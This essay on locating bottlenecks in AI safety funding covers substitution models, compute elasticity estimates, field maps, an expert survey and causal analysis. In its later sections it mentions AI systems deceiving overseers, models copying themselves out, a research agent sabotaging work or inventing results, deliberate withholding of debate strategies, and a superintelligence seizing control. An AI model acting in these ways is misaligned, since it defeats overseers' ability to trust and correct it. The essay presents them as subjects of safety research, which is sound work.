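|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 60 | 0 | 4 | Unlimited |
| 0.25 | 70.8 | 0.13 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
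| 0.5 | 75 | 0.28 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 77.5 | 0.39 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 78.7 | 0.44 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 80 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The advice to a donor depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, even though total output changes fairly little between an elasticity of 0.25 and infinity. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, hiring juniors is the better choice. At an elasticity of about 2.3, hiring juniors and the alternative are equally good.

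These functions have constant returns to scale, so doubling both juniors and supervisors doubles output. To allow for problems getting harder, we can treat Y as research effort and model progress as the logarithm or a root of Y. This lowers the value of a junior and a supervisor by the same factor, so a supervisor is still worth 11 juniors. Diminishing returns therefore affect how much money the field should get, but not how to divide a small addition between juniors and supervisors.

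### Bottlenecks depend on price and move

In the fixed-proportions model, an input is either the bottleneck or worth nothing at the margin. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra juniors still add something, but supervision is more limiting, and how much more depends on how many supervisors and juniors there are. An extra supervisor would be worth about 11 extra juniors if there were 15 supervisors, but about six if there were 20.

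The price of a supervisor matters just as much. If a supervisor cost twelve times a junior's salary, hiring one would be slightly worse than hiring twelve juniors, even though 40 juniors still had no place. The price should include everything it takes to get the supervisor, such as raises for existing staff or the value of the research that stops when an experienced person leaves another group. The field may gain nothing if a supervisor just moves from one group to another.

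The best purchase also changes as the donor keeps buying. Suppose the donor hires eight more supervisors, for a total of 23, who can take 92 of the 100 juniors. A ninth new supervisor would add about 2.1 units, while five more juniors for the same money would add about 2.2. The donor should therefore switch to hiring juniors, even though eight of the current ones still have no place. If supervisors and juniors must combine in fixed proportions, the change is more abrupt, because ten new supervisors raise output from 60 to 100 and an eleventh adds nothing unless more juniors arrive.

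The elasticity also affects how much a field loses by having the wrong mix. The original 100 juniors and 15 supervisors cost as much as 175 juniors. If the field spent the same money on 80 juniors and 19 supervisors, output in the fixed-proportions model would rise from 60 to 76, a gain of 27%. At an elasticity of 0.5, the best mix would be about 85 juniors and 18 supervisors, but output would rise only from 75 to 78. Correcting the balance is still worthwhile if juniors can get by with less supervision, but the gain is much smaller.

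Helping existing supervisors take on more people may be cheaper than hiring new ones. Suppose administrative help, such as an office manager's, lets each of the 15 supervisors guide five people instead of four. This increases the number of places from 60 to 75 and, at an elasticity of 0.5, raises output from 75 to about 86. Reaching 75 places by hiring would take nearly four new supervisors, so the administrative help is better value if it costs less than hiring them.

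Factory managers follow similar advice called the theory of constraints, which Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist turned management writer, popularised in his 1984 novel *The Goal*. A production line can work no faster than its slowest stage, so saving time at any other stage doesn't increase output. Goldratt told managers to find the slowest stage, get as much out of it as possible, make the rest of the factory keep to its pace, and only then spend money on adding capacity there. They should then look for the slowest stage again, since it is probably now a different one.

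Most of this carries over to the research field. Its managers should free supervisors from paperwork before recruiting more, and should stop admitting trainees they have no place for. But Goldratt's production line is close to the fixed-proportions model, and research depends less strictly on having every input. A machine can't work on a part that hasn't arrived, while a junior researcher can make some progress without a supervisor. A factory manager can also see unfinished parts piling up in front of the slow machine and count the finished goods, whereas in research a pile of applications can have several causes and there is no agreed way to count the output.

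### Estimates from AI companies

Applying the CES formula to a real field requires knowing the elasticity. The nearest estimates come from capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more powerful. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how well researchers' labour can substitute for compute, to find out whether AI systems that did researchers' work could keep speeding up AI progress without more chips. If labour and compute are strong complements, even a million automated researchers would soon lack the compute to run their experiments.

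The study used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to keep costs down will use more compute per employee. The size of that change shows how easily the company can substitute compute for labour, which is what the elasticity of substitution measures.

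Whitfill and Wu estimated this in two ways:

- In the baseline version, the inputs are labour and the raw amount of research compute. The elasticity came out at 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes. Compute had become far cheaper relative to wages, and companies had moved heavily towards it.
- In the other version, the inputs are labour and the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The elasticity came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean fixed proportions. Although chips had become cheaper, the largest models had grown so fast that each of these experiments cost more, and companies had kept paying for them.

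The two results suggest opposite bottlenecks. If small experiments are informative enough, clever researchers can make up for a lack of compute, but if ideas eventually need testing at full scale, extra researchers achieve little without extra compute.

It is hard to say which version is right. The baseline uses somewhat better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of the companies' training runs to the equation shouldn't change the answer, and it changed it completely. The other version has a more basic problem, which is that the companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the companies' training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments each company could run never changes in the data. The assumption also puts the same series of numbers on both sides of the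 equation, so the close fit proves little. Whitfill and Wu warned that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio had changed.

Whitfill and Wu's other checks mostly agreed with their main results. The elasticities were 2.30 and about zero using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, and 1.49 and −0.77 using only the years from 2020. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the baseline elasticity fell to 0.89. They described this as similar to the main result, although a value below 1 makes labour and compute complements, so even the baseline finding that they are substitutes depends on how compute is priced.

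More recent work has not settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements, with an elasticity between 0 and 1, and sets aside the question of experimental compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, explain that whether an input becomes a bottleneck depends on how complementary it is to the others, and that this can change over time. For example, human labour could become a bottleneck if AI agents can do most of the research process but lack research taste, the ability to pick promising questions. One of the biggest unknowns they list is how AI companies divide their research spending between people, data and compute, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess at much of this a year earlier.

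### What is missing for safety research

No comparable estimate seems to exist for safety research, and there are good reasons not to use the estimates from AI companies instead. Some safety work is theoretical and needs hardly any compute, while some needs access to the largest models. Whitfill and Wu also counted all employees as one kind of labour, so their figures can't be used to work out how far junior researchers can replace supervisors, even within the companies they studied.

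People who model safety funding therefore choose the elasticity themselves. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled two stocks. One is research, which includes knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI systems, and the other is influence over the companies that develop AI. A CES function combines the two into "preparedness", which determines the chance that advanced AI turns out well. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders, who were then spending at most 3% of their capital on AI risk each year, should spend at least 5%.

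Their advice on what to buy depends on the elasticity of substitution between research and influence. They assumed that the field already had more research than influence, relative to the importance of each, and that adding research cost less. In the model, the best plan is to spend heavily on influence if the two are very poor substitutes, and almost everything on research if they are perfect substitutes. The elasticity is one of about 40 settings that the user chooses. Cook, who supplied the default values, said he had thought about some of them for only five minutes.

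In the same model, returns depart from the logarithmic rule. On a scale based on the chance of success, the best plan scored 0.09 with a tenth of the $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer assumed was available, 0.32 with the full amount, and 0.67 with ten times as much. Under logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in money would have added the same amount to the score, but here the second added more than the first. This is because the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so progress raises it little until preparedness gets near the level that safety requires.

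Cook guessed that doubling research spending in a given year would produce 23% more progress that year. At that rate, spending ten times as much would produce about twice the progress. According to Dalton, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky had the same intuition about giving a charity ten times as much, but only within the range of funding he was considering.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured even the overall productivity of safety research, meaning how much a given amount of it reduces the chance of a catastrophe. In his model, a regulator wants to cap the monthly risk without delaying AI development by more than a year. In one scenario, safety research has to cut the risk from the final system to about a fifty-seventh of what it would otherwise be. That takes at least 17 months with all of a company's compute, and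 the deadline allows 30. If safety research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, it would take more than 34 months, and the regulator couldn't meet both goals. Gan fitted the productivity to the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Compute is the only input to safety research that he models, so a shortage of supervisors would appear only as lower productivity.

A donor choosing between juniors and supervisors doesn't need an exact elasticity, though. In the example with 100 juniors and 15 supervisors, supervisors are the better buy at any elasticity below about 2.3. The donor only has to believe that a junior researcher can't easily replace a supervisor, which few people who have run a research group would dispute. The number of people each supervisor can guide and the cost of hiring another supervisor matter more, and a donor can learn both by asking the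 groups that employ them. If each supervisor could guide six people instead of four, there would be 90 places, and at an elasticity of 0.5 a supervisor would be worth about 7.4 juniors instead of 11.

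## Mapping the whole field to find gaps

Field mapping means listing and comparing all the areas, people or grants in a field to see where effort is going and where it is missing. A map may reveal an area that a donor has never heard of because nobody they know works on it. Donors also need to find research groups before they can ask them how many people each supervisor guides.

Someone mapping the field decides what belongs to it, divides it into areas, counts the papers, people or money in each, rates how valuable each area is, and looks for highly rated areas with few papers or people, or little money. A different choice at any of these steps can change the list of gaps.

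### Choices that create or hide gaps

Anyone mapping AI safety research has to decide whether to include AI ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the two literatures and found that only the safety papers used words for catastrophic risks or for backdoor attacks, in which a hidden trigger makes a model misbehave. The ethics papers concentrated on bias, fairness and harm to people, and gave much more space to jobs and the environment. Someone who maps only the safety papers may report a gap in research on jobs that ethicists are already filling.

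What counts as safety research also changes over time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as safety research and is now a standard part of building commercial models. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), one writer's dataset of the field's history, shows the number of RLHF papers rising from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Its 2025 figure for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is 657. How large interpretability looks therefore depends partly on whether the mapper still counts RLHF as safety research.

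People also tend to divide the areas they know more finely than the rest. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, warns that it probably favours the areas the researcher knows best. Splitting an area leaves fewer staff in each part, so the most finely divided areas will seem to have the most gaps unless the mapper also divides the area's importance among its parts.

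Counting people and counting papers can give opposite results. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment" (improving a model's behaviour by training it on its own output). But it lists only 18 outputs there, compared with 44 for sparse coding, a branch of interpretability that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. Most of the 500 work at AI companies, which don't have to publish what they learn.

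Head counts can also be very rough. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* estimates that between 2 and 20 full-time staff work on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. That tenfold range spans two points of neglectedness on 80,000 Hours' scale.

### A survey of 53 experts

Rating the areas is harder than counting, because someone has to judge research that nobody has done yet. In *Expert Survey*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate 105 sub-areas of technical research in 20 categories. The researchers took most of the list from recent literature and revised it after talking to about 15 specialists.

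The team invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written the papers it used as examples of each sub-area. About 10% of them (53) responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent picked the categories that matched their expertise and rated the sub-areas in them. They made 546 assessments in total, or about ten per person and five per sub-area.

For each sub-area, respondents said how strongly they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

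- Importance: solving the sub-area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of additional, targeted investment over the next two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements" on the sub-area's challenges.

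O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They left out 29 sub-areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question, and ranked the other 76. These came top, with the number of raters in brackets:

| Sub-area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
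| Testing for knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Six of the top ten sub-areas were evaluations, or tests, of dangerous abilities. Research on how several AI agents behave together also scored well, while the mathematical theory of deep learning came last. Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one sub-area a 4 or more on both questions.

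The summary also picks out eight sub-areas that respondents thought important but not tractable with $10 million over two years:

| Sub-area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling who and what can reach a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Securing the supply chain for hardware and software | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Understanding how language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 |
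| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Encrypting weights and managing the keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Running models in sealed-off hardware | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting altered models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, or finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal | 4.25 | 3.25 |

The longer table in the results includes a ninth, iterated distillation and amplification, which trains strong systems with the help of weaker ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the security work needs coordinated programmes costing more than $10 million and lasting two to five years, and that governments are well placed to pay for them. "Not tractable" is slightly too strong, because a 3 means neutral and only two of these averages are below it, so most raters were unsure what $10 million would achieve rather than sure that it would fail.

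### How far to trust the ranking

The order at the top depends on very few people. If one of the three who rated the importance of predicting new abilities had chosen "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", the sub-area's promise score would have been 18.4, moving it from first place to sixth. If that person had skipped the question, the sub-area would not have been ranked. The three sub-areas at the bottom also had three raters each. Small groups are more likely than large ones to produce extreme averages, so sub-areas with few raters tend to land at the top and bottom of a ranking like this.

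Respondents rated whole categories at a time, so some apparent patterns probably come from the same few people. Three of the top five sub-areas belong to one category, with three or four raters each. Four of the eight difficult sub-areas belong to another, with four raters each. So the support for tests of dangerous abilities and the pessimism about security come from fewer independent opinions than the number of high or low scores suggests.

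Respondents may also have favoured their own research. O'Brien and colleagues asked people to rate only what they knew, partly hoping this would make any bias similar across the list, but the survey was anonymous, so they couldn't check. Respondents also didn't all rate the same sub-areas, so the 4.67 from three specialists in weapons tests and the 4.00 from nine people who rated iterated distillation may reflect different standards.

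Multiplying the two ratings is a fairly minor problem. If answers were scored from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the top five would stay in the same order, and controlling access to weights would drop only from 44th to 48th. The more serious problem is that the answers don't measure how much good the work would do. Someone who strongly agrees that an area would significantly reduce the risk gives it a 5 whether it would prevent a tenth of the expected harm or nearly all of it. A promise score of 20 therefore doesn't mean twice as much good per dollar as a score of 10.

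The list of the 15 most promising sub-areas doesn't match its stated rule, which was an average of at least 4 on both questions. Two of the 15 averaged below 4 on tractability, including the work on how language models reason, which is also on the list of difficult areas. Two other sub-areas met the rule but were left out, one on communication between AI agents and one on models that can accommodate several sets of values.

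O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask how neglected each area was, but their tractability question partly covers this because it is about additional money. Respondents who thought an area already had enough money should have given it a low score, so the question combines the tractability and neglectedness terms of the ITN formula. But to answer it well, they needed to know what other funders were doing. Open Philanthropy, for instance, had given $25 million for tests of AI agents on realistic tasks and planned to spend $40 million across 21 research areas, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues call evaluations "undercapitalized" without comparing funding for evaluations with funding for other areas.

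The survey left out governance on purpose, so it can't help a donor choose between technical and policy work. The importance question also assumes that somebody will put the solutions into practice. An area can therefore score highly even if companies would ignore its methods, so the scores don't show bottlenecks in adoption.

The broad support for evaluation and monitoring is more reliable than the exact ranking. Sixteen people rated detecting hidden abilities, more than for any other sub-area, and their scores averaged 4.38 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, with little disagreement. Nine people rated the monitoring of agents, and at least 14 rated evaluation methods, with similar results. Some of the low scores for theory also come from more than three or four raters. Applying control theory, the mathematics of keeping changing systems stable, averaged 3.09 for importance among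 11 raters and 2.60 for tractability among ten. But a two-year limit puts theory at a disadvantage, because theory often takes longer to produce anything measurable.

Disagreements among the raters are also worth a funder's attention. Twelve people rated AI systems whose safety can be proved mathematically. Their tractability ratings averaged a near-neutral 3.33, but were so spread out that some people must have strongly agreed that $10 million would bring real progress and others strongly disagreed. A funder could learn more by asking both sides why than by collecting another twelve ratings.

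### Counting money and papers

Maps based on spending don't require experts to guess, and the field has had them for a decade. Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, estimated that the field spent about $6.6 million in 2016, roughly twice the 2015 total, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received the largest share. In the version published by the research group AI Impacts, he explained that funding was easier to assess than other measures and a little more objective, though the number of people or the impact of their work might matter more.

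Spending can grow without much more research getting done. Farquhar pointed out that several key researchers had left universities and non-profits for DeepMind and OpenAI, where salaries were higher. Their moves raised total spending but may have had less effect on research output.

Farquhar also found that strategy, policy and outreach had not kept up with the rest of the field. According to the Future of Life Institute, he suggested more master's and doctoral courses in AI strategy and policy to supply the missing people. The courses would help if the work lacked trained people, but if it lacked jobs, their graduates would not find work. Spending figures can't show which was lacking. *A genealogy of AI safety* records that governance grants later grew from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023.

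The same dataset shows that money and publications can diverge widely. It contains only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, and the writer calculated that the area's share of scientific attention was 37 times what this would predict. Interpretability would therefore look almost empty to a funder who checked only the grants, but crowded to one who checked only the papers. The grant total is probably low because companies pay for much of the research through salaries, and charities often fund whole organisations rather than specific lines of work. The writer also warns that the number of events recorded in each area partly reflects how hard they looked.

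Lists of papers also have weaknesses. The 2025 edition of the shallow review, the third in an annual series, covers the year to 30 November 2025. Arb Research collected more than 2,000 links and kept about 700, so a low count may reflect an editor's choice as much as a lack of research. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and admitted that they mostly captured work on problems clear enough to write a paper about. One commenter, apparently from AE Studio, said that the three outputs listed for the company's neglected approaches had invented titles, and that a critique listed beside them did not exist. A donor should open the links before treating a low count as a gap.

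*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviewed the safety research that AI companies had published. It also analysed the companies' incentives, which can help a funder predict which gaps companies will leave open. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a company that may want to understate what its model can do to meet a regulatory standard, and so has less reason to pay for tests that reveal hidden abilities. A charity or government has a better case for funding an area like that than one that companies will soon enter for commercial reasons.

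The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sets out research that the field needs but, as O'Brien and colleagues note, doesn't explicitly rank the directions. An unranked list is probably easier to agree on because nobody has to see their own area come last. A funder can use it to find areas to look into, but still has to choose between them.

The most ambitious map of grants is Trace, a database built by Manifund, a platform for charitable funding. It covers about $2.8 billion of AI safety funding and more than 4,500 grants, going back to 2003. Anyone can look up what an organisation has received or what a funder has supported, so it is useful for finding out who already funds similar work. It is less reliable for comparing research areas, because AI assigned most of the cause labels, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. Where funders don't report their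 donations, Manifund enters its best guess.

Large sums are still missing from the map or not linked to specific research. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Trace attributes $47 million to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund over its history, but only 9% of that consists of individual grants, so the database doesn't show which research the other $43 million or so supported. Coefficient Giving's public list, one of Trace's sources, omits a $160 million grant announced in July 2026 and another of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. For comparison, the list shows $240.6 million in 2026 so far for Coefficient Giving's main AI fund.

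Organisations that do several kinds of work are also hard to categorise. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* examined $34.2 million in grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and found that between $28.2 million and $30.6 million went to AI, depending on how mixed organisations are classified. The difference hardly matters when comparing AI with biosecurity, which got less than $3 million. But within AI safety, one non-profit may use the same grant to study evaluation, interpretability and security, so how the mapper classifies it can determine whether an area looks underfunded.

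### What an empty cell can mean

Some maps include a problem with no research agendas assigned to it. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* sorts research agendas by which of 13 core problems each would help with if it succeeded. It assigns 29 agendas to the problem that a system's goals may not carry over to new situations, 26 to the problem that a superintelligent system could fool its human supervisors, and none to the problem that any plan good enough to prevent a catastrophe may be too complex for people to check.

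A donor might conclude that this last problem is badly neglected, and perhaps it is, because it concerns future systems and most researchers study existing ones. The best evidence would be people with credible ideas who had tried and failed to get funding.

Or perhaps nobody knows how to begin. Any test would need a plan that people can't understand and a way to know whether the plan was good. In that case, an ordinary call for proposals would mainly attract people willing to relabel their existing work. The shallow review includes a "graveyard" of agendas known to be inactive, and a donor could ask the people behind them why they stopped.

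Somebody may also be working on the problem in private. The review names organisations that had no public technical output that year but were otherwise active. Funding can also be hard to see. In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society resilient to AI. By 1 November it hadn't published a list of them. A donor who funds an apparent gap in the meantime may duplicate one of those grants.

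The cell for plans too complex for people to understand may instead be empty because of how the taxonomy sorts research. In a method called debate, AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge a claim that would otherwise be too hard to check. Debate seems relevant to such plans, but the reviewers must have put it in another cell. They describe their assignments as best guesses.

Research on young people's safety offers a clearer case. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026) found six groups of safety measures that had no counterpart in an established taxonomy from MIT. These included adapting safeguards to a child's stage of development, helping children disengage from AI companions, and giving teachers the resources they need. The MIT taxonomy covers what an organisation can do to its model, data and governance, while these measures concern children's development and their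 relationships with parents and teachers. A map that used the MIT headings would not show a lack of work on these measures as a gap, because it would have no cell for them.

O'Brien and colleagues had a milder version of the same problem. Their respondents proposed 16 research directions that weren't among the 105. All 20 sub-areas of fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy went unranked for lack of raters, as did tests of whether AI systems can do AI research. A missing rank in these cases is not evidence of how valuable or neglected the work is.

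### Checking whether a gap is a bottleneck

Even a real gap in a valuable area may not be what holds the field back. That depends partly on what other work can't be done until the gap is closed. Most maps don't record this, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists five gaps in the security of AI agents and explains how they depend on one another. Better benchmarks come first, because without them researchers can't measure progress on two of the other gaps. Part of one of those two also requires rules about who is accountable when an agent causes harm. The lack of a certification scheme is the only gap that people could close completely now.

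A donor who scored the five gaps separately might choose certification because it is the most tractable. The survey recommends starting with the benchmarks, then working on certification and accountability in parallel. Benchmarks make the later work more productive, so the value of funding them includes some of what that work achieves. Separate scores would leave this out unless the scorer added it.

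The bottleneck may also lie in a crowded area, where a head count would show no gap. Companies, non-profits, universities and governments all work on evaluation methods, but respondents to the expert survey still described a large and urgent need for better automation and tools. A few engineers building tools that everyone could use might do more for the area than another team running its own tests.

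O'Brien and colleagues asked about obstacles in free-text questions at the end of each category, and the answers they report are more helpful for finding bottlenecks than the scores. Of the 31 respondents who favoured the leading work on dangerous abilities, five wrote that the main bottleneck was a lack of funding for top talent. For research on predicting which abilities emerge as models grow, one respondent wanted support for independent researchers and academics to work with the most advanced models, but worried that this research might also help developers make AI more capable.

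These two kinds of work rank next to each other at the top, but $10 million would not do the same for both. It could pay people to build tests, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model if the company refused. In that case, a donor might do better to support someone negotiating with companies, or with a government that could require them to grant access. Five comments and one comment are thin evidence, but a donor can use them to work out what to ask the people doing the work before deciding what to fund.

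## Tracing one outcome back to the step that holds it up

Causal analysis starts from a single outcome and works backwards through the steps it requires to find the one holding it up, whereas a field map starts from a list of areas. Causal analysis covers much less of the field, but a donor can use it to see where a particular plan is likely to fail and what it would cost to improve its chances.

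The outcome has to be specific. "Safer AI" is too vague, because almost anyone could say that their project contributes to it. A better outcome is that in 2030 the leading AI companies check every new model with a test that reliably shows whether it is deceiving them. The donor then works backwards, asking what has to happen just before each step, until they reach something they can fund now. They mark which steps are all necessary and which are alternatives to each other. Finally, they estimate the chance of each step and ask which spending would raise the chance of the outcome most per dollar.

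The result is a theory of change, a written chain of steps by which someone expects a piece of work to lead to an outcome. Researchers can also write one forwards, starting from the project they already want to do, but then the steps tend to get vaguer the further they are from the researchers' own work. For example, "We will publish the test and companies will use it" leaves out at least one large step. Someone working backwards reaches that step early and has to say who at the company would decide to run the test, and why they would bother.

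### A worked example

Suppose the plan for the deception test has four steps, all of them necessary. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers finish the test in time | 0.5 |
| It works | 0.3 |
| AI companies adopt it | 0.4 |
| It carries over to later models | 0.6 |

The chance that all four steps succeed is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.036, or 3.6%. A donor can afford one of two grants. One would pay for engineers to build the test into the companies' software, which would raise adoption from 0.4 to 0.6. The other would pay for more experiments, which would raise the chance that the test works from 0.3 to 0.36.

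| Grant | Chance of the whole | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | |
| Engineers | 0.054 | 0.018 |
| Experiments | 0.043 | 0.007 |

The test is more likely to fail at the research stage than at adoption, but the donor should still pay for adoption. In a chain like this, multiplying the chance of any one step multiplies the chance of the final outcome by the same factor. The engineers multiply the chance of adoption by 1.5, while the experiments multiply the chance that the test works by only 1.2. To match the engineers, the experiments would have to raise the chance that the test works to 0.45.

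If the same money could add the same number of percentage points to any step, the least likely step would be the best target. Ten extra points would bring the total to 0.048 if they went to making the test work, 0.045 for adoption, 0.043 for finishing in time and 0.042 for later models. But a step's chance is often low because the step is hard, and then money may barely raise it.

The answer would also reverse if the engineers cost more than two and a half times as much as the experiments, because the experiments would then achieve more per dollar. A donor who can afford both gets a gain of 0.029, more than the 0.025 from adding the two separate gains, because experiments are worth more when companies are more likely to use their results.

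### Alternative routes

Now suppose a regulator might require companies to run the test. If there is a 50% chance of this, independent of what the companies decide, the chance that they end up using the test is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the chance of the whole outcome is 0.063. The engineers now add only 0.009, because there is a 50% chance that the regulator would have required the test anyway. The experiments add 0.013. With these numbers, the experiments become the better grant once the chance of regulation passes 37.5%.

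A step is more valuable when several routes depend on it. Suppose another group is working on a different deception test. The original has a 9% chance of being ready, working and carrying over to later models, the new one has a 5% chance, and the two succeed or fail independently. Both depend on the same companies being willing to run such tests, which has a 40% chance. The chance that at least one test succeeds and is run is then 0.4 × (1 − 0.91 × 0.95), or about 5.4%. Raising the chance that the companies are willing to 60% adds 2.7 percentage points, 50% more than it did with one test. This is one reason to look closely at the later steps, which many projects share.

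### Diagrams of how AI could go wrong

Causal analysis can also start from a disaster. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) starts from one in which an AI system far more capable than people seizes control from them. It takes its structure from the published literature and uses two kinds of diagram from risk analysis. A fault tree traces the disaster back to the events that could cause it, and marks where several events must all happen and where any one would be enough. An influence diagram adds the decisions that could interrupt those events.

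A catastrophe is easier to prevent when several things must all go wrong for it to happen. If it requires three, halving the chance of any one of them halves the danger, so the donor can pick whichever is cheapest to halve. Prevention is harder when there are alternative routes to the catastrophe. If one route has a 10% chance and another has a 2% chance, closing the smaller one completely still leaves a 10% risk, while halving the larger one reduces the total from about 12% to about 7%.

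The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which published its report in 2022, drew a much larger diagram. It expanded an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements about AI risk. In the new diagram, the boxes are hypotheses, for example about how quickly AI systems will improve once they match people, or whether training might give a system goals of its own. Arrows show how an answer to one question affects the answers to others. The project also built a software version that could take probabilities.

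Someone looking for a bottleneck can follow the diagram's arrows from a kind of safety research to the assumptions it needs. If a method helps only when AI systems improve gradually, a donor who expects a sudden jump should not fund it, even if it scores well on a map. Two people who disagree about a grant can also trace their disagreement to one box, and might then pay for a study of that question. But the diagram organises existing arguments, and it can't supply the numbers.

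*Why They Disagree* (2025) compared three debates about AI and found that pessimists and optimists about existential risk disagree mainly about causal mechanisms and about whether dangerous systems will emerge and whether people can control them. A diagram can show these disagreements, so there is some evidence that diagrams suit the debate about existential risk. They would help less with the debate about AI companions, where people also disagree about definitions and values.

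Putting trustworthy numbers on such diagrams is still an unsolved problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, collects questions about how to structure a risk model, how detailed to make it, how to combine evidence with expert judgement, and how to check and update the result. It covers misuse of AI for hacking and for weapons of mass destruction, and some ways of losing control of AI systems, but offers no complete quantitative model for any of them.

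### Safety cases and their missing evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power, as *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* explains. The writer starts from the claim that the system is safe enough and breaks it into smaller claims, until each can be supported by evidence that someone else can check. Any claim that still lacks evidence becomes a research question.

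The UK AI Security Institute has used safety cases in this way to plan research. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagined an AI company that uses an AI agent to do AI research. They asked what it would take to show that the agent isn't sabotaging the work, for example by inventing results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It might run for 12 hours, do what would take people a week or two, and send back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

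The developers train the agent through debate. One copy breaks its answer into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true, under rules meant to make honesty the winning strategy. The argument that this is safe needs four claims, all of them necessary:

| Claim | Support in the sketch | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned to debate as well as the rules allow | Extra training brings little improvement; results from simpler games | Evidence that the agent isn't avoiding good strategies on purpose |
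| An agent that debates well is mostly correct | Theoretical arguments and a proposed debate method | Evidence that human judges make few systematic errors, and that small errors don't change the final answer |
| The agent stays about as honest in use | Continued training under the same rules | Evidence that developers have set up the retraining properly |
| A few errors can't cause a disaster | The isolated data centre, which developers reset after every job | Evidence that the isolation holds |

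Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case from the sketch. In two places they left the evidence box blank. They only suspected that the main way training fails is deliberate avoidance of good strategies, and they did not know how to show that small errors leave the final answer unchanged.

They call the lack of evidence about avoided strategies a major gap. An agent might never use a certain counterargument in training, so training never reinforces it and people never learn of it. The sketch lists six early ideas for detecting this. One is to keep training the copy that estimates probabilities while holding its opponent fixed. If the opponent's score doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. Such a list is more useful to a researcher than a high score for "scalable oversight" (the general problem of supervising systems that people can't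 easily judge), because it includes an experiment and the claim its result would support.

The sketch also shows that the gaps depend on one another. Ruling out that an agent is avoiding some strategies is much more useful if the rules of the debate reward the right answers, since an agent that explores every way to win a badly designed game may just become better at misleading the judges. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case. A funder who paid only for research on avoided strategies could end up with a solution that can't be used until the judging improves.

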